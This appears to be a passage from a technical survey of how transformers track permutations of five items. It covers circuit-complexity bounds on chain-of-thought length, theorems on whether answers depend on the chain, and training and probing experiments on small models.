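Their argument replaces writing a chain token by token with checking every possible chain in parallel. Suppose a model writes c·log₂ n tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens. The number of possible chains is V^(c·log₂ n), which equals n^(c·log₂ V), a polynomial in n. A circuit can therefore contain a separate section for each chain. Each section is given its whole chain in advance, so it can check all the tokens at the same time. For each token, a copy of the forward pass takes the input and the earlier tokens in the chain and tests whether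 the model would write that token next. If the model always picks its most probable token, exactly one chain passes every test, and the circuit outputs the answer that follows from it. The circuit is a few levels deeper than one forward pass.

For 1,024 swaps and ten tokens that each name one of the 120 orders, the circuit needs 120¹⁰ sections, or about 6 × 10²⁰. That is too many to build, but the number of sections still grows polynomially with the length of the list. With one token per swap, the circuit would need 120^1,024 sections. That growth is not polynomial, so the argument fails.

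Guessing and checking also gives a lower bound that does not rest on a conjecture, if the model's precision is constant. A chain of T tokens then becomes a constant-depth circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates whose size is V^T times a polynomial. Permutation tracking includes parity, so by Håstad's bound the number of tokens must grow at least as fast as n^(1/(d − 1)) for a circuit of depth d. This grows faster than a logarithm but is small in practice. For a circuit of depth 21 and a list of a million swaps, it is about 2.

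### How much shorter than the list?

For any constant k, the model can skip intermediate orders and write only every k-th one. It fetches the next k swaps together and looks up their combined effect in a table of 120 × 10^k rows, which is 120,000 rows for k = 3, whatever the length of the list. Adding layers is more efficient than enlarging the table, because each further round of merging doubles the number of swaps that one token can cover. The chain has n/k tokens, which is still linear in n. Hand-built weights can achieve these savings, but small trained models save much less.

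A linear chain is the best possible for one simplified kind of transformer. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, studied unique hard attention, in which each attention head copies only one vector. They proved that if such a model solves a task with a chain that grows more slowly than the input, one can determine its answer by fixing only part of the input. The proof has three steps:

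1. A careful choice of a small share of the inputs, once fixed, leaves every vector in the model dependent on at most c of the others. The number c depends on the layers, heads and alphabet but not on the length.
2. Fixing at most c × H × L further inputs for each token of the chain, where H is the number of heads per layer and L the number of layers, makes the whole chain constant.
3. If the chain grows more slowly than the input, most inputs are still free at this point, but the answer can no longer change.

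If c × H × L were 100, for example, fixing a tenth of the inputs in the second step would freeze a chain of n/1,000 tokens. This is a contradiction for permutation tracking, because ten different final orders are possible as long as even one swap in the list is free. The chain's length must therefore be at least a constant fraction of n. Amiri and colleagues derive from this a general rule for finite-state tasks, that a hard-attention model needs no chain for tasks in AC0 and a chain of linear length for all others.

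The result is unconditional, but it does little to explain why five items are especially hard to track. Under the same rule, a hard-attention model needs a linear chain of thought even to track a light switch, while a log-precision model with ordinary attention can do so without any chain of thought. Hard-attention models need long chains partly because they cannot take averages.

The linear bound also fails for ordinary attention if the vectors can grow polynomially with the input. One average can then collect a whole block of swaps, each in its own part of the vector. A table for log₂ n permutations has 120^(log₂ n) rows, about n^6.9, which is polynomial. With two rounds of such tables, a single pass can combine (log₂ n)² swaps. Since a log-precision model with such vectors can do any TC0 computation in one pass, a chain of about n/(log n)² tokens is enough. For 1,024 swaps, that would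 be 11 tokens, but this requires a table with 6 × 10²⁰ rows.

Under a conjecture by He and colleagues, every log-precision transformer whose accuracy on A5 approaches 100% needs a chain of at least about n/log n tokens. The block method uses fewer, so the conjecture can only be true if the size of the vectors is limited. For models with vectors of fixed size, which are closer to real ones, how fast the chain must grow with n is an open question. Guessing and checking cannot settle it, because a large enough constant-depth circuit can solve the S5 word problem. The circuit can divide the list into blocks of n^(1/r) swaps and combine them in r rounds, using tables of about 120^(n^(1/r)) rows. Guessing and checking therefore cannot prove a bound above roughly n^(1/r), however large the constant r is.

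Amiri and colleagues ask the more practical question of whether a more realistic transformer can both represent and learn a sublinear chain of thought for parity or a similar task. Enormous lookup tables do not settle this question, since no realistic training run would find them.

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves a bound for ordinary attention, but only for one layer and a different task. The prompt gives a function f on n elements as a table, and the model must apply f many times in succession to a starting element. A layer with H heads, vectors of d entries and p bits per number needs a chain of thought of at least about √(n/(H·d·p)) tokens. In the proof, two people each know half of the table. They can simulate one step of the chain by exchanging their halves of each attention sum, which takes about 2·H·d·p bits. A shorter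 chain would let them follow f through the two halves with fewer messages than a known theorem about communication allows.

Here n is the number of elements, not the length of the list of swaps. Five items have 120 possible orders however long the list is, so the bound doesn't grow with the list. Even for a tiny layer with one head, 64 entries and 16 bits, the bound is √(120/1,024), which is less than 1. Peng and colleagues' theorem shows that chains must lengthen when the number of things to look up becomes too large for the layer, but it doesn't answer the five-item question.

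### What the chain has to contain

All these bounds concern the number of tokens. He et al. asked what depends on the tokens' content, for any transformer, regardless of its training. They compared the model's accuracy with the task's ceiling, the best accuracy a shallow circuit of a given depth and size can reach. For long random lists from A5, Miles and Viola's conditional result puts this ceiling barely above 1/60, the accuracy of a blind guess. They proved three theorems, which they call Necessity, Depth and Locality.

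The necessity result concerns a model that finishes its chain and must then answer after someone replaces the chain with text that does not depend on it, such as a row of dots or a copy of the question. The model's accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling, because its answer now depends only on the shallow procedure that produced the replacement and on one more forward pass. Two shallow circuits in sequence are still a shallow circuit. A model that was always right about A5 would therefore drop to about 1.7% accuracy on long lists.

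Depth extends this to a shallow circuit that takes the question as input and tries to imitate the model's chain. If the circuit's chains had nearly the same probabilities as the model's, the model would answer almost as well after reading them. But Necessity limits the model's accuracy after such a replacement to the ceiling. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the two distributions of chains must therefore differ by at least the model's accuracy with its own chains minus the ceiling. For a model with 90% accuracy on A5, the difference is at least about 0.88.

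The tokens of a successful chain therefore have to build on one another over a number of rounds that grows with the input. A model that drafts the whole chain at once and revises it a fixed number of times cannot exceed the ceiling. But the number of rounds can be much smaller than the number of tokens. With the merging tree, a system could write a correct chain by revising its whole draft about log₂ n times.

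Locality concerns the answer, which the model reads from the question and the finished chain in a single pass, so a shallow circuit can do the same. The work that one pass could not do is already complete by then. In the eight-swap example, the circuit only has to copy the last order, DCEBA.

None of the three theorems requires the chain to be readable by a person. A model could secretly swap the names of the 120 orders, writing CADBE wherever the true order was BACDE, and be just as accurate with a suitably changed lookup table. The chain would still be necessary, but its plain meaning would be false. The theorems also do not imply that a chain is faithful, meaning that it gives the real reasons for the answer. They show a weaker property, that the answer depends on information in the chain.

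He and colleagues also constructed two transformers that write identical, correct chains but react differently to shuffled tokens. Each chain lists the n running products and then repeats the final one 2n + 1 times. One model answers with the most common product in the chain, so shuffling has no effect. The other checks whether the chain is in sequence and gives a fixed answer if it is not, so shuffling reduces its accuracy almost to chance. Erasing the chain is a cleaner test than shuffling it, because shuffling can lower accuracy through the way the model reads its chain, even when the chain still contains the answer.

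The theorems do not apply to tasks whose accuracy ceiling is 100%, such as tracking four items. Like the circuit bound, they also concern growing inputs, so a model can still answer correctly on a short list without its chain of thought.

### Solutions that carry over to longer lists

A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training on short lists will find them. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) proved a formal version of this objection in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*. They studied an idealized learner that receives every correct chain up to some length and chooses the simplest transformer that fits them. Earlier work had shown that this learner succeeds on longer inputs if a program in a small language called C-RASP can produce the chain. Such a program can count earlier tokens of a given kind, compare the counts and read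 positions a fixed distance away.

Kraus and colleagues proved that any problem a C-RASP program can solve by writing a chain is in TC0, as long as the vocabulary is finite and the position information is of a standard kind. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no such program can track five items by writing a chain. The two-layer construction is not a C-RASP program because it searches the list for the swap numbered k. A C-RASP program can count to k but cannot do this search.

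This seriously limits what we can conclude from the existence proofs, but it only shows that the idealized learner will fail when the test lists outgrow the training lists fast enough. The learner could still succeed on lists that are, say, twice as long as those in training, and real training may differ from the idealized kind.

The same paper gets around the barrier by placing a unique marker, or signpost, next to each item in the input and having the model repeat the marker when it processes that item. To find the fifth swap, the model searches for a token equal to marker 5, which works the same way in short and long lists. Training examples start from random marker numbers so that training covers the high numbers before the model has to use them.

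A second change to the format means the model doesn't have to find the latest of several entries. The chain records each change with both the old and the new value. If a switch is initially off and the chain contains "off to on", "on to off" and "off to on", there are two changes to "on" and one away from it, so the switch is on. The model can determine this by counting the entries, whatever their order. Kraus and colleagues proved that with both format changes and an unlimited supply of markers, the idealized learner can learn any computation that a Turing machine can do, using a chain whose length is proportional to the machine's running time plus the length of the input.

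Their experiments fit the theory. They trained six-layer transformers on S5 with a maximum length of 30 and tested them on lengths up to 60. With signposts, the models still worked at about 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes improved the results further. These figures come from the best three runs, so a typical run may do worse.

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that gradient descent, the usual training method, can train a transformer to write chains of thought that extend to longer problems. Kraus and colleagues point out that its result for permutation tracking also relies on markers, with a separate identifier for every step, so the vocabulary grows with the list. A proof by Jiang and colleagues keeps the vocabulary finite but needs a special kind of position information that no language model has yet used.

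Real models have a fixed vocabulary, but they also have a fixed context window, the maximum number of tokens they can process at once. A window of N tokens has room for at most N/2 items with a marker each, so N/2 markers are enough. Numbers written in ordinary digits don't give the same guarantee, because digits are a finite alphabet and the theorem applies again. They may still help in practice, since the model can read the step number instead of counting steps.

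## Small transformers trained on the problem

Researchers train small transformers from scratch on permutation tracking alone to find out which solutions training produces. A program can generate unlimited new lists with exact answers, and the researchers control the number of layers, the training targets and the length of every list. If a model succeeds, suitable weights exist and training can reach them. Failure is harder to interpret, because the architecture may not allow a solution or training may have missed one. Control tasks can help separate these explanations. For example, one pass can track a 60-hour clock at any length, so a model's failure on that task comes from training rather than the architecture.

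### The first direct test

Li and colleagues tested their theory on S5. Each permutation in the input took seven tokens, five digits and a pair of brackets, and the model had to give the five digits of the final order. The models had different numbers of layers but the same vector size, 512 entries. Each trained for up to a million steps, with 64 new lists per step, in one of three ways:

- With no help, the only training target was the final order.
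- With hints, the model also had to predict the running products at earlier positions, but it never read them back.
- With a chain of thought, the model learned to write the running products one after another and read each of them before writing the next.

A chain of thought provides many more training targets than a single answer does, so it could help simply by supplying more information. The hints control for this by supplying the same information without giving the model extra passes.

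Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing one of five digits. With one, the models solved the task unless they had only a few layers. Hints did help on another task, where they let shallow models add numbers modulo 7 over lists of moderate length.

A model with a chain was scored as correct only if it predicted every token of the chain correctly, given the correct chain up to that point. Such a model would also have written the whole chain correctly by itself. For models without a chain, only the final order counted. A model that tracked the first ten permutations of a list of twenty and then lost track would also have scored about 20%. The experiment therefore shows that a chain helps a great deal, but it does not show how many permutations a model can track in a single pass.

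### Erased chains and control groups

He and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments in 2026, mainly on A5, with one token per permutation. Their models had two, four or eight layers and vectors of 512 entries. They trained each model for 6,000 to 16,000 steps on batches of 256 lists, and usually ran each setting three times with different random seeds.

Models that learned to write every running product had an accuracy of 1.000 at every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced the finished chains with filler tokens, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, close to the 1/60 (0.0167) expected from guessing. This matches the necessity theorem, under which a model without its chain can do only what a shallow circuit can.

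The match is weaker evidence than it looks. Accuracy also fell to 1/60 in two cases where the theorem does not imply a drop: the 60-hour clock, which one pass can solve, and A5 lists of only eight permutations, which four-layer models can learn to track without a chain. A model that has only learned to read its answer from the chain will fail on any task when the chain is removed. He and colleagues accept this explanation for the easier groups.

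Their shuffling experiments also show how much accuracy depends on how a model reads its chain. Some models were trained on chains that ended with 2n + 1 copies of the final product. After the researchers shuffled the tokens of these chains, accuracy at 32 permutations was between 0.690 and 1.000 across twelve architectures. A simple classifier given only the count of each token scored 1.000, so some of the transformers missed an answer that could easily be recovered from the token counts. For models trained on chains from another trained model, shuffling reduced accuracy to between 0.032 and 0.077, and the classifier did little better on those chains.

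Models that never had a chain provide a better test of the circuit argument. He and colleagues gave them the correct running product as a target at every position, the same kind of help as the hints. These are the results for four-layer models on lists of 128 permutations:

| Task | Number of states | Best possible for a shallow circuit on long lists | Measured without a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
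| 60-hour clock | 60 | 1 | 1 |
| Even permutations of four items, plus a five-hour clock | 60 | 1 | 1/4 |
| S5 | 120 | 1/60, if TC0 ≠ NC1 | 1/60 |
| A5 | 60 | 1/60, if TC0 ≠ NC1 | 1/60 |

The clock and A5 have the same number of states, and the models had the same vocabulary and training. Only the rule for combining two inputs differs, so the gap between 1 and 1/60 can't come from the size of the task or a lack of training targets. However, a model trained on four items plus a clock fell far short of what its architecture allows, so a low score alone doesn't prove an architectural limit.

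### How far one pass gets

The models without a chain of thought predicted the running product at every position, so the researchers could see where each model's accuracy dropped. The tracked prefix, as He and colleagues define it, is the longest opening stretch of the list in which accuracy is at least 90% at every position. It was about 8 permutations long with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. With two and four layers, its length stayed about the same when the lists got longer.

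He and colleagues describe this as a bound on the number of sequential steps in a pass. But if the models applied one permutation per layer, those with 2, 4 and 8 layers could track only 2, 4 and 8 permutations. They track more, so they must combine permutations in parallel. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) showed that transformers can do this with an associative scan. If each layer does one round of merging in pairs, L layers can cover 2^L permutations.

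| Layers | One permutation per layer | Merging in pairs | Measured by He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | about 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | about 30 |
| 8 | 8 | 256 | about 110 |

The smaller models did better than merging in pairs would allow, which is possible because each layer's eight attention heads can combine more than two blocks at once and the 90% threshold permits some errors. The eight-layer models did worse than the pairwise limit. Going from two layers to four nearly quadrupled the tracked length, at about one layer per doubling, but going from four to eight took about two layers per doubling. The test may explain part of the shortfall, since it used lists of at most 128 permutations. At 256, the models had trained too little to solve even the clock.

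Merrill and Sabharwal measured the same relationship over a wider range, with 6 to 24 layers and 100 million training lists from A5. They recorded the last position at which a model was at least 95% accurate and kept the best run for each depth. The results fit the line d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8, where d is the number of layers and n is the tracked length. The line gives about 23 permutations for six layers and 310 for 24. Each doubling of the length required 4.8 more layers, slightly above the four needed in their hand-built construction.

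For eight layers, the line gives about 31 permutations, while He and colleagues measured 110 with the same vector size and far fewer training lists. The difference in threshold seems too small to explain the gap, so the training methods probably matter. Each measured length is only a lower bound on what a given depth can do, and the growth with depth is more reliable than any single figure.

Widening the vectors helped much less. In a six-layer model, doubling the number of entries added only about seven permutations to the length the model could track. If that trend continued, a six-layer model would need vectors of about 2^49 entries to match the length the line predicts for 24 layers. This agrees with the theory that a little extra depth can replace an enormous lookup table.

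In *Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models* (2026), Heo, Ngotiaoco and colleagues repeated the test on A5 with models of one to eight layers. The sequence length that transformers could track again grew with depth, roughly as a logarithmic-depth bound predicts. But deep models were hard to train, and in some architectures a deeper model did worse than a shallower one. Heo and colleagues treat the reason as an open question.

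Experiments show that the single-pass limit matters at ordinary list lengths. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), a standard transformer gave the correct final order for 0.85% of lists of 256 swaps, about what guessing among the 120 possible orders would give, while a recurrent model reached 97.3%. Such experiments cannot confirm the circuit theorem, because it concerns lists that grow without bound.

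### Solutions that training missed

Two of He and colleagues' results are better explained by failures of learning than by the limits of a single pass.

The researchers trained four-layer models on shorter chains, in which the model wrote only every k-th running product, so a list of n permutations took n/k steps. The full chain of n steps worked, but every model with a shorter chain stayed at chance. Yet a four-layer model can track about 30 permutations in one pass, so it should be able to combine two with the last product it wrote. He and colleagues conclude that a chain helps only when its length grows with the input, but a chain of n/2 steps also grows with the input, and it failed.

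A likely reason is that skipping a step removes the partial successes that training builds on. In a full chain, each new product depends on two tokens, the previous product and the next permutation, which have 60 × 60 = 3,600 combinations. If the model writes every second product, each one after the first depends on three tokens, with 216,000 combinations. Knowing any two of the three doesn't help predict the result, because the third is random and makes all 60 products equally likely. A model that has learned to use only two therefore scores no better than chance, so training gets little signal of progress.

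The same explanation fits the models trained to predict only the final answer. They learned nothing on any of the four groups, even on the 60-hour clock with just eight moves. He and colleagues say these runs neither support nor test their theorems.

The second result is that the models reached an accuracy of 1/4 on the even permutations of four items combined with a five-hour clock. This group is solvable, so a shallow circuit can find the exact product. Its 60 states fall into 15 sets of four, and counting alone can identify the right set. The models found the right set at least 99.9% of the time but chose the right state within it only 24.9% to 25.1% of the time.

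A second round of counting, as in the method for three items, would have given the exact state. Four layers should be enough for this, but training never produced it.

These averages cover positions from the sixteenth onward. On A5, four-layer models tracked about 30 permutations, so they apparently lost track later there than on the group that is easier in theory. Perhaps the counting solution improved accuracy so quickly that the models never learned the merging solution. He and colleagues do not test this explanation, but the comparison shows that a task's circuit class is a poor guide to how easily a transformer learns it.

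Models had difficulty learning even the parity of the final permutation in S5 (whether it is odd or even), which requires only counting. With targets at every position, all eight runs learned parity at length 128, but only five of eight did at length 64 and none of three did at length 256. A model trained with only the final answer as a target was still at chance after 120,000 steps.

Other work has found similar gaps between what transformers can express and what they learn. *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers* (2024) looked for logarithmic-depth solutions on sequences of 64 symbols, for which six layers should be enough in theory. Training found an accurate solution for more than half of the automata tested, though not always at the predicted depth. For some automata, even the deepest models did not learn an accurate solution.

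The solutions that transformers learn may not work on longer lists. Liu and colleagues found that transformers learned shallow solutions for a wide variety of finite-state machines but generalized poorly to lengths outside the training range. Models trained to write down intermediate states, with attention biased towards recent tokens, learned the step-by-step method instead.

Writing out the steps makes learning easier, but it can still be difficult. Kraus and colleagues found that even with a chain of thought, S5 took more training than parity or true-or-false expressions, and results depended more on the random seed. On longer lists, their models often retrieved the wrong marker or item. They suggest that the larger number of tokens per step made training noisier, and that their models may simply have needed more training.

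The order of training examples also matters. Merrill and Sabharwal could not train their models on long lists directly, so they began with lists of two permutations, then four, and kept doubling the length. They suspect that when training starts with long lists, errors at early positions turn the training signal from later positions into noise.

### Rewarding only the final answer

In all these successful experiments, the researchers chose the intermediate steps and trained the models to predict them. Developers of large language models also use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own chain of thought and receives a reward if the final answer is correct, but no information about which steps were right.

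He and colleagues tried this with four-layer models on lists of 32 permutations from A5. They first trained the models on correct chains for 3,000 steps, which left accuracy well below 1, and then used one of three reinforcement learning algorithms for 1,500 steps. Final accuracy was 0.709 to 0.804. If every wrong step spoils the answer, about 99% of individual steps were correct. When the researchers erased the chains, accuracy fell to between 0.014 and 0.019.

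These models could already write running products before reinforcement learning began. The experiment shows that they still relied on their chains afterward, but not that rewards alone can teach a model to write a chain. An earlier attempt started with models that were already perfect. Every chain earned the same reward, so the algorithms had nothing to reinforce and the models did not change.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) analyzes mathematically when outcome-based rewards can teach a model to work step by step. In its task, the input lists the links of two separate paths, each with n points, and names a starting point on one of them. The model has to name the end of that path. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a reduction from the S5 word problem shows that no fixed-depth transformer can always do this in one step. A one-layer transformer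 can do it by writing out the path one point at a time.

A model could also earn the reward inefficiently, by wandering back and forth along the correct path before reaching the end. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training still teaches the model to walk straight to the end if enough training examples are easy, meaning they start close to the end.

Easy examples matter because the reward provides almost no guidance on hard ones. Suppose an untrained model has a 10% chance at each step of jumping to an unrelated point. After such a jump, it is equally likely to finish at either end, because the two paths are symmetric. If it starts five steps from the end, it avoids a jump with probability of at most 0.9^5, or 59%, so the reward still depends on whether it tends to move forwards. From 100 steps away, that probability is below 0.003%, so the model earns the reward almost exactly half the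 time whatever small change training makes to its weights.

According to the theorem, if a share c of the training examples start within some fixed distance of the end, then after a training time at most proportional to n²/(cε²), the model takes each step forwards with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds even for starting points farther from the end than any in training. If every training example instead starts at least some fixed fraction of the path from the end, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n.

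The proof relies on strong assumptions. The model has a single layer with a simplified, linear form of attention, and training changes only the weights that determine where it attends. Before training, the model must already be biased towards moving forwards rather than backwards. The positive result also requires that training include no examples of medium difficulty, though the researchers' experiments suggest that this condition is unnecessary. Following a path is a different task from composing permutations, so the theorem applies to permutation tracking only by analogy. That analogy would support including short lists in training.

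Ran-Milo and colleagues also tested the idea on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter language model, using systems of arithmetic equations. They rewarded correct final answers and the required format. After training only on problems of complexity 15, the model solved 52.9% of new problems at that level. Training on an even mixture of complexities from 1 to 15 raised this to 96.2%. A mixture of complexities from 1 to 10 gave 91.6%, even though it included no problems of complexity 15. Including easy problems still helped when the researchers kept the number of difficulty levels and the share of the hardest problems the same. Training only on very easy problems failed.

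## What trained models compute inside

A transformer that correctly tracks thirty permutations might merge neighbouring blocks of permutations, or apply the permutations one at a time, with several steps in each layer. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish such methods, so researchers examine the vectors inside the model, mainly with probes and patching.

### Probes and patching

A probe is a small classifier that takes the vector at one position and layer and predicts some quantity, such as the running product at that position. Researchers leave the model's weights unchanged, train the probe on vectors from one set of lists, and test it on vectors from another. If a linear probe predicts the correct order out of 120 almost every time, the vector contains the order in an easily readable form.

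A model may not use information that a probe can recover from its activations. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) had six language models count identical items. A linear readout recovered the count from the vector at the final position, but editing that vector along the readout's direction did not change the answer. A failed probe is also weak evidence that a model lacks the information. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a yes-or-no property that a model had learned and represented as the product of two others. Linear probes could read those two but scored only 51% on the property itself.

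Patching tests what the model uses. Suppose researchers change the first swap in the eight-swap example from (1 2) to (1 3), so that the final order becomes DAECB instead of DCEBA. They run the model on the changed list but overwrite some of its vectors with those from the original list. If the answer returns to DCEBA, the overwritten vectors carried the effect of the first swap. To measure partial effects, let D be the log-probability of DCEBA minus that of DAECB. The score is then

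(D after patching − D on the changed list) / (D on the original list − D on the changed list).

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the original answer. Patching can locate information that affects the answer, but two different computations may produce the same pattern of scores.

### Four algorithms and their traces

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li and colleagues applied both tools to GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of openly available language models. Most of their experiments started from Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model already trained on general text. They generated a million lists of 100 permutations from S3, the permutations of three items, and another million from S5, then trained models to predict the running product at every position. S3 is a useful comparison because a fixed number of layers can solve it at every length.

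They considered four algorithms:

- The sequential algorithm applies one permutation per layer, from left to right.
- The parallel algorithm finds every running product within a fixed number of layers, as counting can for S3.
- The associative algorithm is the associative scan, which merges neighbouring blocks.
- The parity-associative algorithm first counts the odd permutations to find out whether the result is even or odd, then works out the rest of the order with a scan.

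Li and colleagues distinguished them by changing the first permutation and then restoring the original vectors at one layer, from the first position up to a cut-off. The shortest stretch that brings back the original answer shows how far the effect of the first permutation has spread. In the eight-swap example, a scan has merged swaps 1 to 4 at the fourth position after two rounds. Restoring three positions at that layer leaves the answer at DAECB, while restoring four brings back DCEBA. The required stretch is one position before any merging, then two, four and eight after each successive round.

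| Algorithm | Stretch that must be restored | Running products a probe can read | Parity a probe can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Grows by one position per layer | Grow by one per layer | No earlier than the product |
| Parallel | Reaches the whole list after a fixed number of layers | All, after a fixed number of layers | All, after a fixed number of layers |
| Associative | Doubles with each layer | Double with each layer | No earlier than the product |
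| Parity-associative | Whole list early for parity, doubling for the rest | Double with each layer | All, after a fixed number of layers |

### The two mechanisms that training produced

On both S3 and S5, some trained models matched the associative pattern and the others matched the parity-associative pattern. Sometimes two models that differed only in the order of their training data matched different patterns. Li and colleagues found no sequential models, and no fully parallel ones even on S3, where a fully parallel solution exists.

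Probes and patching always agreed on which group a model belonged to. In both groups, the number of running products that a probe could read grew roughly exponentially with depth. Probes could also read the parity from the intermediate layers of the parity-associative models, but in the associative models they could read it only at the last layer or not at all. When Li and colleagues restored a stretch of intermediate length in a parity-associative model, the answer moved only partway back, because the model recovered other features of the order but got its parity wrong.

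The parity-associative models also had heads in their early layers that attended mainly to odd permutations, which is consistent with counting them. In an S5 model, the strongest such head gave odd permutations significantly more attention than even ones at 84% of the list lengths tested. The highest figure for a head in an associative model was 6%. In associative models, the strongest attention links formed a rough tree, connecting positions that were farther apart in later layers.

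Li and colleagues point out that a model using the algorithm must show these traces, but a model could also show them for other reasons. The results rule out plain step-by-step simulation in these models more firmly than they establish a clean scan.

### The parity shortcut

Eight swaps always produce an even permutation, so 60 of the 120 orders can be ruled out without composing the swaps. For example, this rules out DCEAB but not DCEBA, which differs only in the order of the last two letters.

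The shortcut saves less work than it seems to. Suppose the model groups the orders into pairs that differ only in which item is A and which is B, such as DCEBA and DCEAB. The two orders in a pair have opposite parity, so a model that knows the parity would only have to track the pair. A step-by-step method can track the pair by treating A and B as identical.

A scan cannot merge blocks of swaps correctly if it knows each block's result only up to exchanging A and B. In the example, the last four swaps turn ABCDE into CBAED, which such a model cannot tell from CABED. The first four swaps give ECDAB. Applying CBAED to that order gives DCEBA, while applying CABED gives DECBA. These results differ in the positions of C and E, so they belong to different pairs. To merge correctly, the model also needs the parity of the second block at every merge.

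Zhang and Li prove a general rule about which partial descriptions of a permutation are enough for merging blocks. For S5, parity is the only useful partial description that satisfies the rule. This may help explain why the parity-associative models were less reliable. Li and colleagues did not work out how those models merge everything except parity, but their probes suggest a brittle method that may rely on memorization.

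The associative models generally stayed accurate on longer lists, and they converged faster and reached a lower training loss. Their accuracy on parity and on the full order improved together during training and fell below 98% at the same list length. The parity-associative models first learned the parity for all 100 positions and only then began to track the order further into the list. On longer test lists, their accuracy on the order fell before their accuracy on parity did.

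### Steering the choice

A model's architecture and starting weights had more effect than its size on whether it learned the associative or the parity-associative algorithm. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained on text, and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights.

Li and colleagues could also steer the choice on S3 by training a model on another task first:

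- Models that first learned to predict only the parity of each running product went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm. This also converted Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one.
- Some models first learned to predict the next token in artificial documents, whose "words" were permutations drawn from four topics with different word frequencies. They always learned the associative algorithm.
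- Training on documents of uniformly random permutations did not change the proportions.

Training on short lists first and then lengthening them had no clear effect on which algorithm the models learned. Two of five GPT-2 models learned the associative algorithm, and three learned the parity-associative one. All five tracked parity and order perfectly at 25 permutations, so the difference in reliability appeared only on longer lists.

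It is still unclear what in the topic documents favours merging. More broadly, *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) leaves open when training favours algebraic shortcuts over composing the sequence step by step or in parallel. The tendencies may also depend on training details. When Zhang and Li partly repeated the S3 experiment with three Pythia models that started from random weights, only one learned parity first. Zhang and Li used fresh lists throughout, whereas Li and colleagues reused a fixed set.

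### Where the tree runs out

The evidence for the associative algorithm is weaker on S5 than on S3. Zhang and Li trained models with 4, 8 and 12 layers on S5, using 36 pairs of random seeds, and none showed the associative pattern. The models either learned parity first or made no progress. This may be because their vectors had 256 entries, compared with 768 in Pythia-160M, and they had no earlier training on text. In one run of the S5 code released by Li and colleagues, performance also stayed at chance, but the run used low-precision arithmetic, and Zhang and Li excluded it from their analysis.

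The models' scores on long lists match what they would get by learning at most the parity of the order and guessing the rest. In the main S5 runs, the predicted order had the right parity 79% to nearly 100% of the time over positions 17 to 100, depending on the run. When the parity was right, the exact order was right 1.65% of the time, which is what guessing among the 60 orders with that parity would give. He and colleagues saw the same pattern across random seeds. Without a chain of thought, their models scored about 1/60 on S5 if they had learned parity and about 1/120 if they had not. On A5, where parity doesn't help, Zhang and Li's models stayed at 1/60, the score expected from guessing.

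Zhang and Li also shuffled the permutations in each list, in 28 runs on seven smaller groups. Shuffling hardly changed a model's predictions beyond the opening stretch that it tracked exactly. At those later positions, the model had only a tally of its inputs. They prove that on long random lists from S5, no method that ignores order can be right much more than 1/60 of the time, so the models' accuracy was already close to the best possible from a tally.

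More training did little to help. A model that trained for five million steps on the permutations of four items tracked only the first nine positions exactly. After that, it almost always had the right parity but guessed among the 12 orders with that parity. Adding layers helped more. On S3, the median length of the exact stretch rose from 6.5 positions with three layers to 39 with twelve. In theory, a fixed number of layers is enough for S3, so this growth suggests that the models were merging blocks even where a better method exists.

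The circuit proof guarantees failure on some long lists but does not describe how models fail. In these experiments, a model without a chain of thought uses its layers as a shallow tree. Accuracy can be close to 100% on lists short enough for the tree to cover. On longer lists, the model has only a parity tally, and accuracy drops steeply to the level that parity allows. This is also consistent with the small-model experiments, where deeper models handled longer lists before accuracy collapsed. A high score on short lists is therefore not evidence that the model has a method that would work on longer ones.

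### Inside models that write the chain

In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) studied the internal computations of models that write every running product, mainly a 12-layer GPT-2-style model on A5. There are 3,600 combinations of a previous product and a next permutation, and 60 of them lead to each new product.

Researchers patched one attention head or feedforward network at a time. The largest effects came from the first layer's feedforward network at the position of the next permutation, and from the last few layers' feedforward networks at the end of the text. Attention carries the permutation between these positions. When the researchers blocked the final position from attending to the permutation's position, the accuracy of a probe for the permutation fell from above 0.9 to almost 0.

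A feedforward network consists of units called neurons, each of which adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to the result. The hand-built lookup table has one neuron per combination, but in the trained model a neuron typically responded to many combinations that lead to the same product. For each neuron, Zhang and colleagues took the 60 combinations for which it contributed most and compared them with the 60 that lead to each product. They assigned the neuron to a product if at least 12 matched, where about one would match by chance. By this criterion, they could assign 90.0% of neurons in the last layer, 79.6% in the layer below and 38.7% in the one below that. Twelve out of 60 is a low threshold, and only about 15.5% of the last layer's neurons matched all 60.

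Two further measures compare the sets of neurons that are active for two different inputs. Both use the overlap, which is the number of neurons active for both inputs divided by the number active for at least one:

- Compression is the overlap for two inputs that lead to the same product.
- Distinction is 1 minus the overlap for two inputs that lead to different products.

Both were close to 1 at every step, so the model represents a product in nearly the same way whichever combination led to it, as a finite-state machine would. But at any one step, the most active neurons included only about a quarter of those assigned to the correct product. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that the model uses partly different neurons at different steps.

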